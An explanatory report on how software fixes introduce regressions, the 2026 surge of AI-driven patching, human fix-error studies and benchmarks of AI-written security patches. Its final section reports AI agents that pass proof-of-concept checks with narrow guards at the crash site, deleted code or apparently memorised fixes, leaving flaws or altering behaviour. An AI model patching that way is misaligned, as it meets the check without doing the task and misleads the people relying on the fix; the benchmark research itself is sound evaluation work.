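# The regression risk of fixes applied at machine speed to safety-critical systems

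## Why fixes carry risk, and why they now arrive so fast

A fix, or patch, is a software change meant to remove a defect. The defect may be a vulnerability, which is a security flaw that an attacker could use, or an ordinary bug that causes problems without an attacker. Most fixes do what their writers intended, but some also break something that used to work. Engineers call this new fault a regression.

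A regression on an office laptop might waste someone's afternoon. It can do far more harm in a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can injure or kill people or cause severe physical damage. Examples include flight controls, infusion pumps, car brakes and the equipment that protects a power grid. The fault that a fix introduces in such a system can be worse than the defect it removed, which is a good reason to change the software slowly. Pressure to change it faster grew in 2026, when AI systems began to find very large numbers of flaws and fixes started to arrive at machine speed, meaning that automated systems write, approve or install them faster than people can review each one.

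### How a fix goes wrong

Take an invented function from an infusion pump, which works out how many hours of a drug remain.

```python
# Before the fix: crashes when the rate is 0
def hours_left(volume_ml, rate_ml_per_h):
    return volume_ml / rate_ml_per_h

# After the fix: no crash, but no answer for a rate of 0.5 either
def hours_left(volume_ml, rate_ml_per_h):
    if rate_ml_per_h < 1:
        return None          # the screen shows "invalid rate"
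    return volume_ml / rate_ml_per_h
```

A nurse sets the rate to 0 to pause the pump, and the display crashes because the program divides by zero. A developer adds a guard. The obvious test is to rerun the input that caused the crash, and the new version passes. (For a security flaw, an input or program that triggers the vulnerability is called a proof of concept, or PoC.) But the new code also rejects a rate of 0.5 ml per hour, which a premature baby may need. The old code handled that rate correctly, calculating that 20 ml would last 40 hours. The developer was probably thinking in whole numbers; the guard should have rejected only rates `<= 0`. Nothing in the original crash report would reveal the mistake, and a test suite without fractional rates would not catch it.

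Efficacy is the probability that a fix fully removes the defect it targets, and the regression rate is the share of fixes that introduce at least one regression. The pump fix removed its defect but introduced a regression, so a team that tests only whether the crash has gone will record a success. A regression rate also means little without the counting method. A team that counts only the fixes it later had to withdraw will report a lower rate than a team that runs a large test suite on every fix, and a week of monitoring will reveal fewer faults than a year.

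Bad fixes come in four kinds, and they need different checks:

- The fix leaves the defect in place, wholly or in part. Perhaps a second screen on the pump does the same division and nobody guarded it. This can be worse than having no fix at all, because people who believe the flaw is gone may drop the precautions they had been taking.
- The fix changes correct behaviour, as the guard does at 0.5 ml per hour.
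- The fix opens a new vulnerability. Suppose the developer also makes the pump store every rejected value in a small area of memory and forgets to limit the length. In normal use everything looks fine. This is a regression as well, since the old code handled the same inputs safely, but it takes someone thinking like an attacker to notice it.
- The fix fails during installation. The code may be flawless, and the pump still loses power halfway through the update, or runs out of storage, or never restarts. Reading the code will not reveal this. Trying the update on real hardware might.

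### The volume of fixes in 2026

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Reporters usually count them in CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In late 2025, Microsoft averaged around 100 a month (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The count rose to more than 200 in June 2026 (The Stack, *Microsoft expands AI security tools, warns busier Patch Tuesdays are ahead*) and at least 570 in July (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*, 2026). It fell to 415 in August, then rose to 974 in September (Harper, *Microsoft Smashes Patch Tuesday Record With 974 Security Fixes*, 2026). In October, Microsoft released 1,411 fixes on a single day, compared with just over 1,100 in the whole of 2025 (Muncaster, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday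 Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*, 2026).

The November release was smaller than October's, but counts of its flaws differ. Krebs on Security gave 1,093. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, found 1,094 on Microsoft's formal list, 726 of them in Windows, and gHale (2026), in *November’s Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities*, had 1,095. Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, gave the highest count, 1,235, and called the month a record even though the same magazine's October figure was higher. The counts probably differ because of what each source included, such as flaws in cloud services that Microsoft repairs itself. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, called the overall count "a bit confusing". Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update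 Review*, settled on about 1,090 and wondered whether the exact number still matters.

The choice of count hardly affects the size of the change, since all of these counts are roughly ten times the monthly figure of a year before. It matters more for calculating a regression rate, which requires dividing by the number of fixes. CVEs also do not match code changes one to one, since one change can close several vulnerabilities and one vulnerability can need several changes. As a rough illustration, if one fix in a hundred introduced a regression (an invented figure), a release of 100 fixes would bring one regression and the November release about eleven.

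Microsoft says the number of fixes is rising because AI is finding more flaws. In *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), published five days before the July release, it told customers to expect more fixes in each release and called the rise "evidence that defenders are getting better". The figures on attacks fit this explanation fairly well, though a vendor would prefer it to one in which its code is getting worse. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws from January to the end of November, 4.7 times the 2025 total. Microsoft marked 21 of those as already used by attackers, compared with 23 in 2025. If attackers were driving the increase, that number should have risen too.

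Other software makers show the same trend. Krebs on Security reported that Google's June 2026 releases contained more than 900 security fixes and that Adobe moved to two security bulletins a month in July. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* quoted a security executive who said Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that were found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, compared with 22 found with an earlier Claude model. The Linux kernel may matter most for safety-critical equipment because so many devices run on it. Its developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to a speech by the head of Britain's cyber agency that Martin (2026) previewed in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

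### The "patch wave" warning

That agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had warned of this on 1 May 2026, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, published *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). Whitehouse began with technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products, and argued that skilled people with AI can now exploit it "at scale and at pace". Whitehouse therefore expected a "forced correction" across every type of software. *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026) quotes that passage at length. Whitehouse urged organisations to prepare for a patch wave, "a rush of software updates". Microsoft released its 570 fixes about ten weeks after the warning.

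The practical advice was mostly to update faster. Computer Weekly reported that organisations should start with systems exposed to the public internet, then work inwards, and should turn on automatic updates wherever suppliers offer them. Where they can't automate updates, they should rank them by risk and accept some trade-offs around disruption. They should replace equipment too old to receive updates, or have its supplier support it again.

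The advice on updating safety-critical systems is conflicting. Paganini reports that the NCSC wants organisations to "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems. *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (Ramirez, 2026) lists automatic updates "including for embedded devices" among the same recommendations. Embedded devices are computers built into other machines, including a great deal of safety-critical equipment. An infusion pump is both safety-critical and an embedded device, so the hospital that owns it has to work out whether to update it automatically or treat it as an exception.

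The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August that faster patching could cause operational problems if testing and recovery cannot adapt safely. Whitehouse's weekly newsletter, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), highlighted the warning. The pressure to patch quickly has since grown. On 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, the NCSC wanted IT teams to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

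### Finding, writing and installing

Automated remediation is the use of software, including AI agents, to write and install fixes without a person doing each step. It is more useful to discuss finding flaws, writing fixes and installing them separately, because a mistake does different damage at each stage, although people often treat all three as one thing.

When an automated system looks for flaws, its typical mistake is a false alarm. A false alarm alone wastes an engineer's time, but it becomes dangerous if somebody then "fixes" correct code, because the change carries the full risk of a regression and brings no benefit. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), which introduced its flaw-finding system MDASH, noted that false positives are an unusually serious problem in the company's most important components. In July, Microsoft described how the Windows version of MDASH tries to filter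 them out. Models from several families first debate each candidate flaw. A separate set of tools then tries to prove that the remaining flaws are real, and engineers see only the findings with the highest confidence.

A mistake in writing a fix goes into the product, like the guard in the pump. Microsoft has kept people involved in this step. In April, Microsoft (2026) said it was automating more of its response to support "remediation at AI speed", but that human developers would still maintain correctness and quality. By July, AI was proposing candidate fixes, looking for related problems elsewhere in the code and choosing which regression tests to run. Microsoft was also building tools to generate and validate fixes from end to end, though humans would still review the code.

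Outsiders can't easily tell whether that review can keep up. A thousand fixes a month is about fifty per working day, which does not sound impossible for a company of Microsoft's size. The strain may be worse for its customers, who have to decide what to do with all thousand at once. Muncaster cited a survey by the security firm Socura in which 22% of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday.

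A bad fix does no harm while it sits in a code repository, but an automatic installer can put it on every machine in a fleet before anyone complains. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which installs Windows updates automatically, monitors reliability signals so that a problem can be contained before it spreads. Microsoft can also use what it calls Known Issue Rollback to undo one faulty change and leave the rest of an update in place. An ordinary rollback returns a system to the version it ran before the fix, which brings back every flaw the update had closed. Neither monitoring nor rollback helps much if the harm happens in the first minute after installation.

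### The four choices

The operator of an affected system can apply a fix immediately, apply it after testing or in stages, mitigate the danger and wait, or leave the defect alone.

Applying a fix at once makes most sense when attackers are already using the flaw. They were already using one of the flaws fixed in the November release, which let a crafted message file make Outlook leak the user's hashed login credentials. Microsoft rated the flaw only "moderate", but a researcher Muncaster quoted wanted the update installed on every Outlook user's machine immediately.

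Delay has also become riskier for flaws that nobody has attacked yet, because a published fix shows attackers where to look. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and Childs judged AI to be better at this than at finding and exploiting new bugs in closed-source software. Microsoft publishes estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and some operators use a low rating as a reason to wait. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable pointed to 14 known vulnerabilities with the lower ratings, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview model produced proof-of-concept exploits for 13 of them, Krebs on Security reported. The sample is small, but a result this one-sided is reason to doubt the low ratings.

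The reason to test fixes before installing them is that fixes can break things. In July, Krebs on Security suggested that end users wait a few days before installing, since it is not uncommon for security patches to make systems unstable and a release of that size probably raises the odds. Waiting takes little effort, but it works only because other people install the patches first. An operator with many machines can use a staged rollout, installing the fix on a small part of the fleet and extending it to more machines only if nothing goes wrong.

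A mitigation, such as isolating a device from the network, lowers the danger of a defect without changing the faulty code. Isolation suits equipment that can work without a connection and in which a regression would do serious harm. But it can have side effects. If a hospital takes a bedside monitor off the network, the monitor may no longer send its readings to the nurses' station.

Most flaws cause no harm if they are left unfixed. Software makers and researchers had catalogued some 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by early November. In the same period, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added 217 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, who gave both figures to Krebs on Security, concluded that security teams should act quickly on those few and keep the rest on their normal schedule. The ratio, about 0.2%, is only a rough guide,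 because CISA can list a flaw only if somebody has noticed an attack on it. A flaw missing from the list in November may also be added in December, so an operator who decides to leave one alone has to keep checking.

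## How often fixes written by people introduce new defects

Published figures for how often human-written fixes go wrong range from about 5% to about 40%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so an engineer who wants a figure for a particular system needs to know how each study measured its rate.

### The main studies

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs that surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. The incorrect fixes include those that left the bug partly in place as well as those that caused a regression. Almost half of them could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, according to a summary on a programming blog, *Incorrect bug fixes*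 (2011). That would be roughly one in ten of all the fixes sampled.

The same blog post quotes Capers Jones, a long-time analyst of software projects, who said that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the share is above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. Jones counted only new defects, so his figure is closer to a regression rate than Yin's. But the quotation gives no sample or counting method, so the figure is hard to check.

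In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010) precisely defined a bad fix. Many inputs may trigger the same bug, and a fix's coverage is the set of those inputs that the new version handles correctly. Its disruption is the set of other inputs that the new version handles incorrectly. An ideal fix covers every bug-triggering input and disrupts nothing. The guard in the infusion pump had complete coverage, since it stopped the crash at a rate of 0, but its disruption set contained every rate between 0 and 1.

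Fixes for one bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, failed in both ways. The developer's first fix skipped one type of function call, with a comment that began "no idea what to do", but still passed the original test case. The second fix handled the missing type but failed the regression tests, and the third worked. The change was fewer than 100 lines and took three months.

Gu and colleagues then looked for bad fixes in public bug databases by reading the histories of bugs that developers had closed and later reopened. They concluded that bad fixes make up as much as 9% of all bugs. This figure describes the whole Apache database, where they found 1,977 bad fixes and 830 duplicate reports of them among 31,201 bugs, although their abstract attaches it to three Java projects (Ant, AspectJ and Rhino). In those three projects, developers had reopened 4% to 7.25% of bugs. Bad fixes explained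 66% to 80% of the reopenings, which is roughly 3% to 5% of all bugs. These figures are undercounts, because a bad fix doesn't always lead anyone to reopen the old bug.

The best numbers for security fixes come from an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, with fixes dated up to December 2016. The researchers searched each project's history for later commits (recorded code changes) that mentioned the vulnerability or its first fix. They excluded cases where all the commits landed within 24 hours, since the developers had probably split one fix into pieces. That left 440 vulnerabilities, 14.2% of the total, and the researchers read 50 of these by hand. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and had introduced a new error in 17; 4 cases had both problems. Applying these proportions to the full set suggests that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about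 5% introduced a new error (14.2% × 17/50 = 4.8%).

With a sample of only 50, sampling error alone could put the regressive share anywhere from about 3% to 7%. The method also misses any follow-up whose author didn't mention the original fix. The typical follow-up came 33 days after a regressive fix and half a year after an incomplete one.

In the largest recent count, Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, examined 97,347 changes that Mozilla merged into Firefox between May 2019 and January 2025, and found that 11,910 of them (12.2%) had introduced new bugs. This isn't a regression rate for fixes, because the changes also include new features and cleanup, but several of the paper's examples are fixes. One restored a missing scrollbar on the Settings page but made the search box jump whenever a search found nothing. Another corrected the address Firefox used when somebody opened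 the Passwords page from the main menu, but made the page appear inside the pop-up when somebody opened it from a pop-up login window. Rerunning the existing tests would not have caught these bugs, since no test covered opening the Passwords page from a pop-up, for example.

The highest figure comes from 5ESS, a telephone switching system that Lucent Technologies developed over two decades. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry studied one subsystem of nearly 2 million lines and concluded that nearly 40% of bug fixes had introduced further bugs. A later journal version, *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, repeats the figure. The way the two researchers traced bugs to their causes gives good reason to doubt it.

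### Why the figures cannot be averaged

An average of these percentages would be meaningless, because they are shares of different things.

| Source | Share | Share of what | What counts as bad | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 14.8–24.4% | Sampled fixes for post-release bugs | Incomplete fix or new defect | Effects on users |
| Jones | 7%, or above 20% in badly structured code | Repairs | New defect | No method given |
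| Gu and colleagues | 9% | All bugs in the Apache database | Incomplete fix or new defect, plus duplicate reports | Reopened bugs |
| Security fixes in 682 projects | About 5% | Vulnerabilities with a known fix | New error | Later commits that mention the first |
| Su and colleagues | 12.2% | All changes to Firefox | New bug | Links that developers recorded |
| Purushothaman and Perry | Nearly 40% | Changes to fix bugs | Further bug | Later fixes to the same lines |

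The share of bugs that get a bad fix is different from the share of fixes that are bad. If a project has 1,000 bug reports, and its developers write fixes for 600 of them, and 60 of those fixes are bad, then bad fixes amount to 6% of the bugs but 10% of the fixes. Someone deciding whether to install a fix needs the 10% figure. People easily confuse the two. For example, the analysis of security fixes cites the 9% from Gu and colleagues as a share of bug fixes, when it is a share of bugs.

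*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which regressions made up 50.1% of the Linux bugs that researchers had classified. This figure is a share of bugs, so it doesn't mean that half of all changes to Linux break something. A project could make a million harmless changes and still have regressions as half of its bugs if it had few bugs of other kinds.

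Any record of fixes should also count incomplete fixes separately from new defects. Apart from giving false confidence, an incomplete fix leaves the operator with roughly the same risk as before, so counting it as a regression would make installing a fix look more dangerous than it is.

Linaro, an engineering organisation that tests Linux, listed 83 regressions against 212 long-term-support releases in 2025, according to its *LKFT Test Stats*. Each release bundles many fixes, so the ratio of 39% doesn't measure the rate per fix. It also matters where the faults were found, because regressions found in such tests may never reach a user, whereas every mistake in the Yin figure did.

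### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

To calculate a regression rate, researchers have to know which change caused each bug. Nobody can read a hundred thousand changes by hand, so many studies use a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005. It works backwards from the repair:

1. Find the commit that fixed the bug, usually by searching commit messages for the bug's number.
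2. Compare the code before and after that commit, and list the lines it deleted or altered.
3. Look up which earlier commit last touched each of those lines. Version-control software keeps this history.
4. Treat that earlier commit as the one that introduced the bug.

If the earlier commit was itself a fix, the researcher counts it as a fix that caused a regression.

If a developer later corrects the pump's guard by changing `< 1` to `<= 0`, SZZ looks up the last commit to change that line and correctly identifies the one that added the guard as the source of the defect. SZZ can't trace the original crash, however, because the fix only added lines, which leaves no old line to look up. Xiao and colleagues note this limitation. They used SZZ only when a bug report linked to the fix but not the cause, and only when the fix changed a single file.

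SZZ can also identify the wrong change as the source of a bug. The change it picks may have only reindented the faulty line, or the code may have been correct when its author wrote it. *How Bugs Are Born*, by Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, describes a feature of the search engine ElasticSearch that downloaded plugins from GitHub. It worked for about seven months, until GitHub changed its interface. SZZ would still attribute that bug to a commit to ElasticSearch, although no such commit had introduced it.

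To measure how accurately SZZ identifies the commits that introduced bugs, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues traced 116 bugs by hand in ElasticSearch and Nova, a cloud-computing program, and compared the results with those of four versions of SZZ. They scored each version by precision, the share of the commits it identified that had introduced bugs, and recall, the share of bug-introducing commits that it identified. The F-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect method scores 1. The four versions had F-scores between 0.44 and 0.77, and their share of true positives never exceeded 63%.

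Errors of this size can distort a regression rate, since wrongly blamed changes raise it and missed culprits lower it. Correcting for this requires checking a sample by hand.

Purushothaman and Perry used a cruder version of this method on the telephone switch. If a later bug fix changed lines that an earlier change had touched, they assumed that the earlier change had caused the bug. They acknowledged that the later fix might have been removing an older defect, but ruled this out after checking some sample data. They also appear to have taken the 40% from a chart of lines that developers changed at least twice, which would leave out every fix that nobody had to touch again. An overall rate near 40% for fixes also seems too high given their other results. Fewer than 4% of one-line changes led to an error, and even among changes of more than 500 lines, only about half did. 95% of changes were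 shorter than 50 lines.

Some projects avoid the guesswork by asking developers to record the cause. The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* tells anyone who fixes a regression to add a "Fixes:" tag naming the commit that caused it. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) counts 90,760 fixes since 2013 for which developers had logged the cause this way. The Firefox figure is based on similar links. A developer who fixes a bug should know more about its origin than a program that compares lines, though developers can also guess wrong or leave the cause unrecorded. Su and colleagues call their 12.2% conservative because some bugs are never found and others are never linked.

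### What raises the rate

The best evidence is for concurrency bugs, which appear when two parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of fixes for these bugs were incorrect, compared with 15% to 24% of fixes overall, using the same definition of "incorrect" for both figures.

These fixes can fail because a new lock can conflict with an existing one. Suppose one task in the pump adds up the dose delivered while another updates the display, and they occasionally corrupt the total by writing to it at the same time. A developer adds a lock so that only one task can use the total at a time. But the display task already holds a lock on the screen, and the dose task needs the screen to show a warning. Sometimes each task holds the lock the other needs, so both wait forever and the pump freezes. A test would reveal this only if it happened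 to reproduce that timing.

Larger changes probably introduce defects more often too. In the 5ESS data, the share of changes that led to an error rose from under 4% for one-line changes to about 50% for changes of more than 500 lines. Line tracing exaggerates this increase somewhat, because later fixes are more likely to touch lines from a long change, and some of those fixes will be for older, unrelated defects. Still, more code means more places to make a mistake, and Purushothaman and Perry cite earlier work by Mockus and Weiss that found the same trend. If size matters, security fixes should be safer than other bug fixes, because the median security fix in the 682 open-source projects changed 7 lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes. The researchers could not determine whether they were.

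It is plausible that developers write more incorrect fixes when they don't know the code, but the usual evidence does little to support this. Yin and colleagues report that developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. The abstract does not give these developers' share of all fixes, which is needed to interpret the figure. If they also wrote 27% of all fixes, their fixes were no worse than anyone else's. If they wrote 10%, their fixes were incorrect more than three times as often as other developers' fixes.

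Ruohonen and Alami (2024), in *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers*, found that device drivers, the code that controls hardware, were the part of the Linux kernel most prone to regressions. Some of this may be because drivers make up a very large part of the kernel. But a driver fix can also work on the developer's machine and fail on a slightly different chip.

Xiao and colleagues traced one such case in Linux's graphics code. A change meant to handle faulty start-up firmware caused crashes on some Intel chipsets. The fix for the crashes used the wrong size for a memory table on an older chipset, and the fix for that introduced a third bug. Fixing all three took 290 days. One of the main developers wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". On average, bugs in chains like this took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions.

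Haste is the factor most relevant to fixes at machine speed, but it has the least evidence behind it. *Incorrect bug fixes* lists tight deadlines first among the causes because they leave developers no time to think about side effects and testers no time to look for them. Leemhuis (2024), in a talk to kernel developers, blamed some regressions in the stable versions of Linux on how quickly maintainers copy fixes into them. The team that does the copying has no simple way to tell whether a fix depends on an earlier change that the stable version lacks. This is a believable explanation from someone close to the problem, but it isn't a measurement. A proper test would compare rushed fixes with unhurried ones of similar difficulty, which is hard to do because emergencies tend to involve harder bugs.

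### The lack of evidence from safety-critical code

None of these studies measured the regression rate of fixes to aircraft, cars, medical devices or grid equipment. 5ESS comes closest because it was a real-time system that had to stay available, but its reported rate is the least trustworthy.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, analysed 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. *General Principles of Software Validation* (FDA, 2002) reports that 192 of those 242 (79%) came from defects that manufacturers had introduced when they changed the software after its first release. Changes to working devices were therefore the main source of software recalls in that period. These figures can't show how often a change introduced a defect, because the FDA didn't count the changes that caused no trouble. The changes also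 included new features, so the 79% doesn't describe fixes alone.

There isn't enough data to tell whether fixes to safety-critical code introduce defects less often than fixes to Linux or Firefox. They might, because manufacturers test this code more and change it less. But it also deals constantly with hardware and timing, two areas where fixes to ordinary software go wrong unusually often. An operator should therefore be wary of assuming a lower rate of new defects just because the software has passed a safety certification.

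### Forming a starting estimate

An operator or manufacturer can still get a usable estimate by starting with the rate from the most comparable study and correcting it with local records. For example, a hypothetical company that maintains the operating software of a bedside monitor might have recorded 60 fixes, 3 of which caused regressions.

In the record alone, 3 of 60 fixes (5%) introduced new defects. With so few fixes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 1% to 14%.

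The closest study is the one on operating systems, which put the rate of bad fixes at 14.8% to 24.4%. That range includes incomplete fixes, which the company's record leaves out, so it needs adjusting. In the hand-checked sample of security fixes, 39 cases had a fix that was incomplete or introduced a new error, and 17 of those (44%) involved a new error. Applying that proportion to the operating-system range gives about 6% to 11%, though the conversion is rough because the two samples are quite different. The company chose 10%.

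Next, the engineers must decide how much the borrowed figure deserves to count. A convenient way is to treat it as a number of imaginary local fixes. If they give it the weight of 20 fixes, a rate of 10% becomes 2 regressions in 20. Then they add the real record:

```text
estimate = (borrowed regressions + local regressions) / (borrowed fixes + local fixes)
         = (2 + 3) / (20 + 60)
         = 5 / 80
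         = 6.25%
```

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial update. It also gives a range, here about 2% to 12%, which is narrower than the range from the record alone.

The weight of 20 is a judgement. A weight of 60 would raise the estimate to 9/120, or 7.5%. Keeping the weight at 20 but starting from 15% also gives 7.5%, and starting from 5% gives 5%. The choice of study therefore doesn't matter very much after 60 local fixes, though it matters a great deal for a company with only five on record. If none of the 60 fixes had caused a regression, the estimate would be 2.5%, which is more believable than zero.

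The local record can understate the regression rate, sometimes by a lot, because recent fixes may contain regressions that nobody has found yet. In 2022 the news site LWN plotted the bugs introduced and fixed in each Linux release, and from version 5.0 onwards the developers seemed to be fixing more than they introduced. When LWN (2025) repeated the analysis, so many more old bugs had been found that the apparent turning point had moved to version 5.8. If the monitor company installed 20 of its 60 fixes last week, it should leave those 20 out of its estimate for now. Assuming that all 3 regressions came from the older fixes, the estimate becomes 5/60, or 8.3%.

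The engineers should also record how they found each regression and separate those caught in testing from those that reached a hospital. If the record grows large enough, they can calculate a separate rate for concurrency fixes. Fixes written by AI need a separate record from the start, since 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that only 26% of AI-written patches in its tests removed the flaw without causing other damage.

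## How often fixes written by AI fail or break something

An AI agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a project's files and running the program. In tests published in 2026, the best agents wrote fixes that stopped the reported crash more than 90% of the time, but only about 60% of the fixes passed when researchers also checked whether the program behaved correctly. The 26% that 1Password reported came from six unusually complex vulnerabilities.

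These figures cover single fixes and exclude damage that builds up over many changes. The newest models they cover are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Developers have released stronger models since, so the rates in December 2026 are probably better than those below.

### Why stopping the crash is weak evidence

Researchers often grade a security fix only by rerunning the proof of concept. An agent can pass that test by blocking only the route to the crash that the proof of concept takes.

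Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, give an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby runs a program in two stages: a compiler translates the source code into simpler instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. The two have to agree on how to pass arguments, the values that a program hands to a function. In this case they didn't:

1. If a call has 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler passes them one at a time. From 15 upwards, it packs them into an array and passes the array.
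2. One kind of assignment adds two arguments to the ones the programmer wrote, so the compiler should start packing at 13. A wrong constant made it wait for 14.
3. Given exactly 13 arguments, the compiler therefore passed 15 separate values.
4. The virtual machine counted 15, took the first value for an array, and read memory it should not have touched.

Mruby's developers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the first value was an array. This stopped the PoC from crashing, but other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way without the check, so a similar assignment to an array still crashed. Also, if the first of the 15 values was an array, it passed the check, and the virtual machine unpacked it as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program then continued with the wrong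 values, without warning.

Agents often repair the place where a program crashes instead of the place where the mistake is. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks with one PoC each. It passed 97.3% of them. The agent edited a function named in the crash report in 81% of its patches. In 92 of the tasks, the developers' repair changed none of the functions named in the crash report, but the agent still edited at least one of them in 64% of those tasks.

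Some of the 97.3% may also come from memory, because the SEC-bench flaws are public and the models may have seen the developers' fixes in training. Shen and colleagues measured how closely each patch resembled the developers' version and, on that basis, counted 22.0% of the Codex patches as memorised. The share was 27.7% for Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Opus 4.8 and 24.3% for the open-source agent OpenHands with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Similarity doesn't prove copying, since some bugs have only one natural fix, but it makes the scores hard to trust as a guide to how well the agents would fix a flaw that nobody has repaired before.

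### Results under stricter checks

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to remove both problems. It has 213 tasks from 32 C or C++ projects, and in each task the correct repair lies outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised fix would no longer fit. The share of patches that looked memorised fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the same three agents.

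They also replaced the single PoC with two collections of inputs generated by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. The first collection set off the same flaw by other routes, and the second held ordinary inputs that should cause no trouble. A task counted as solved only if the fix stopped every crash in the first collection, matched the output of a hand-checked reference fix on the second, passed the project's existing tests, and caused no new memory errors.

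The results below are percentages of the 213 tasks, for 7 of the 11 agents that Shen and colleagues tested.

| Agent and model | Stops the original PoC | Stops related crashes too | Behaves correctly | Solved (passes everything) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
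| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The PoC score exaggerates success and can also rank agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks. Atlantis and RoboDuck, specialised repair systems from a 2025 competition, both did worse than general-purpose agents running the same models.

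When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the score for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks.

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original PoC but failed another check. In 41 of them, it put a narrow guard next to the crash, much as in mruby. Other patches stopped the crash but changed the program's results. In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, a loop skipped certain faces of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 gave the loop a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the loaded model. Another agent, Buttercup with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped a crash in a network-monitoring program by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. A few agents, like the infusion pump's developer, rejected valid inputs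 along with the dangerous ones, but this was less common than a guard that was too narrow.

The "behaves correctly" column compares each fix with the correctly repaired program, so a failure can mean that the fix left old wrong behaviour in place rather than that it caused a regression. Two of the component checks come closer to measuring the regression rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex caused memory errors on ordinary inputs in 1.9% of tasks and failed at least one of the project's own tests in 10.3%.

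PatchBench probably makes agents look worse than they would on a typical flaw, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the crash report points to the wrong place. But its checks are sometimes too lenient. A manual review showed that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check fixed the root cause only partly.

#### Tests written by the maintainers

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) checked AI fixes differently, by running each one against the test that the maintainers had added with their own fix. Experienced developers often add such a test when they fix a bug, to record how the repaired code should behave. The study covered 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust.

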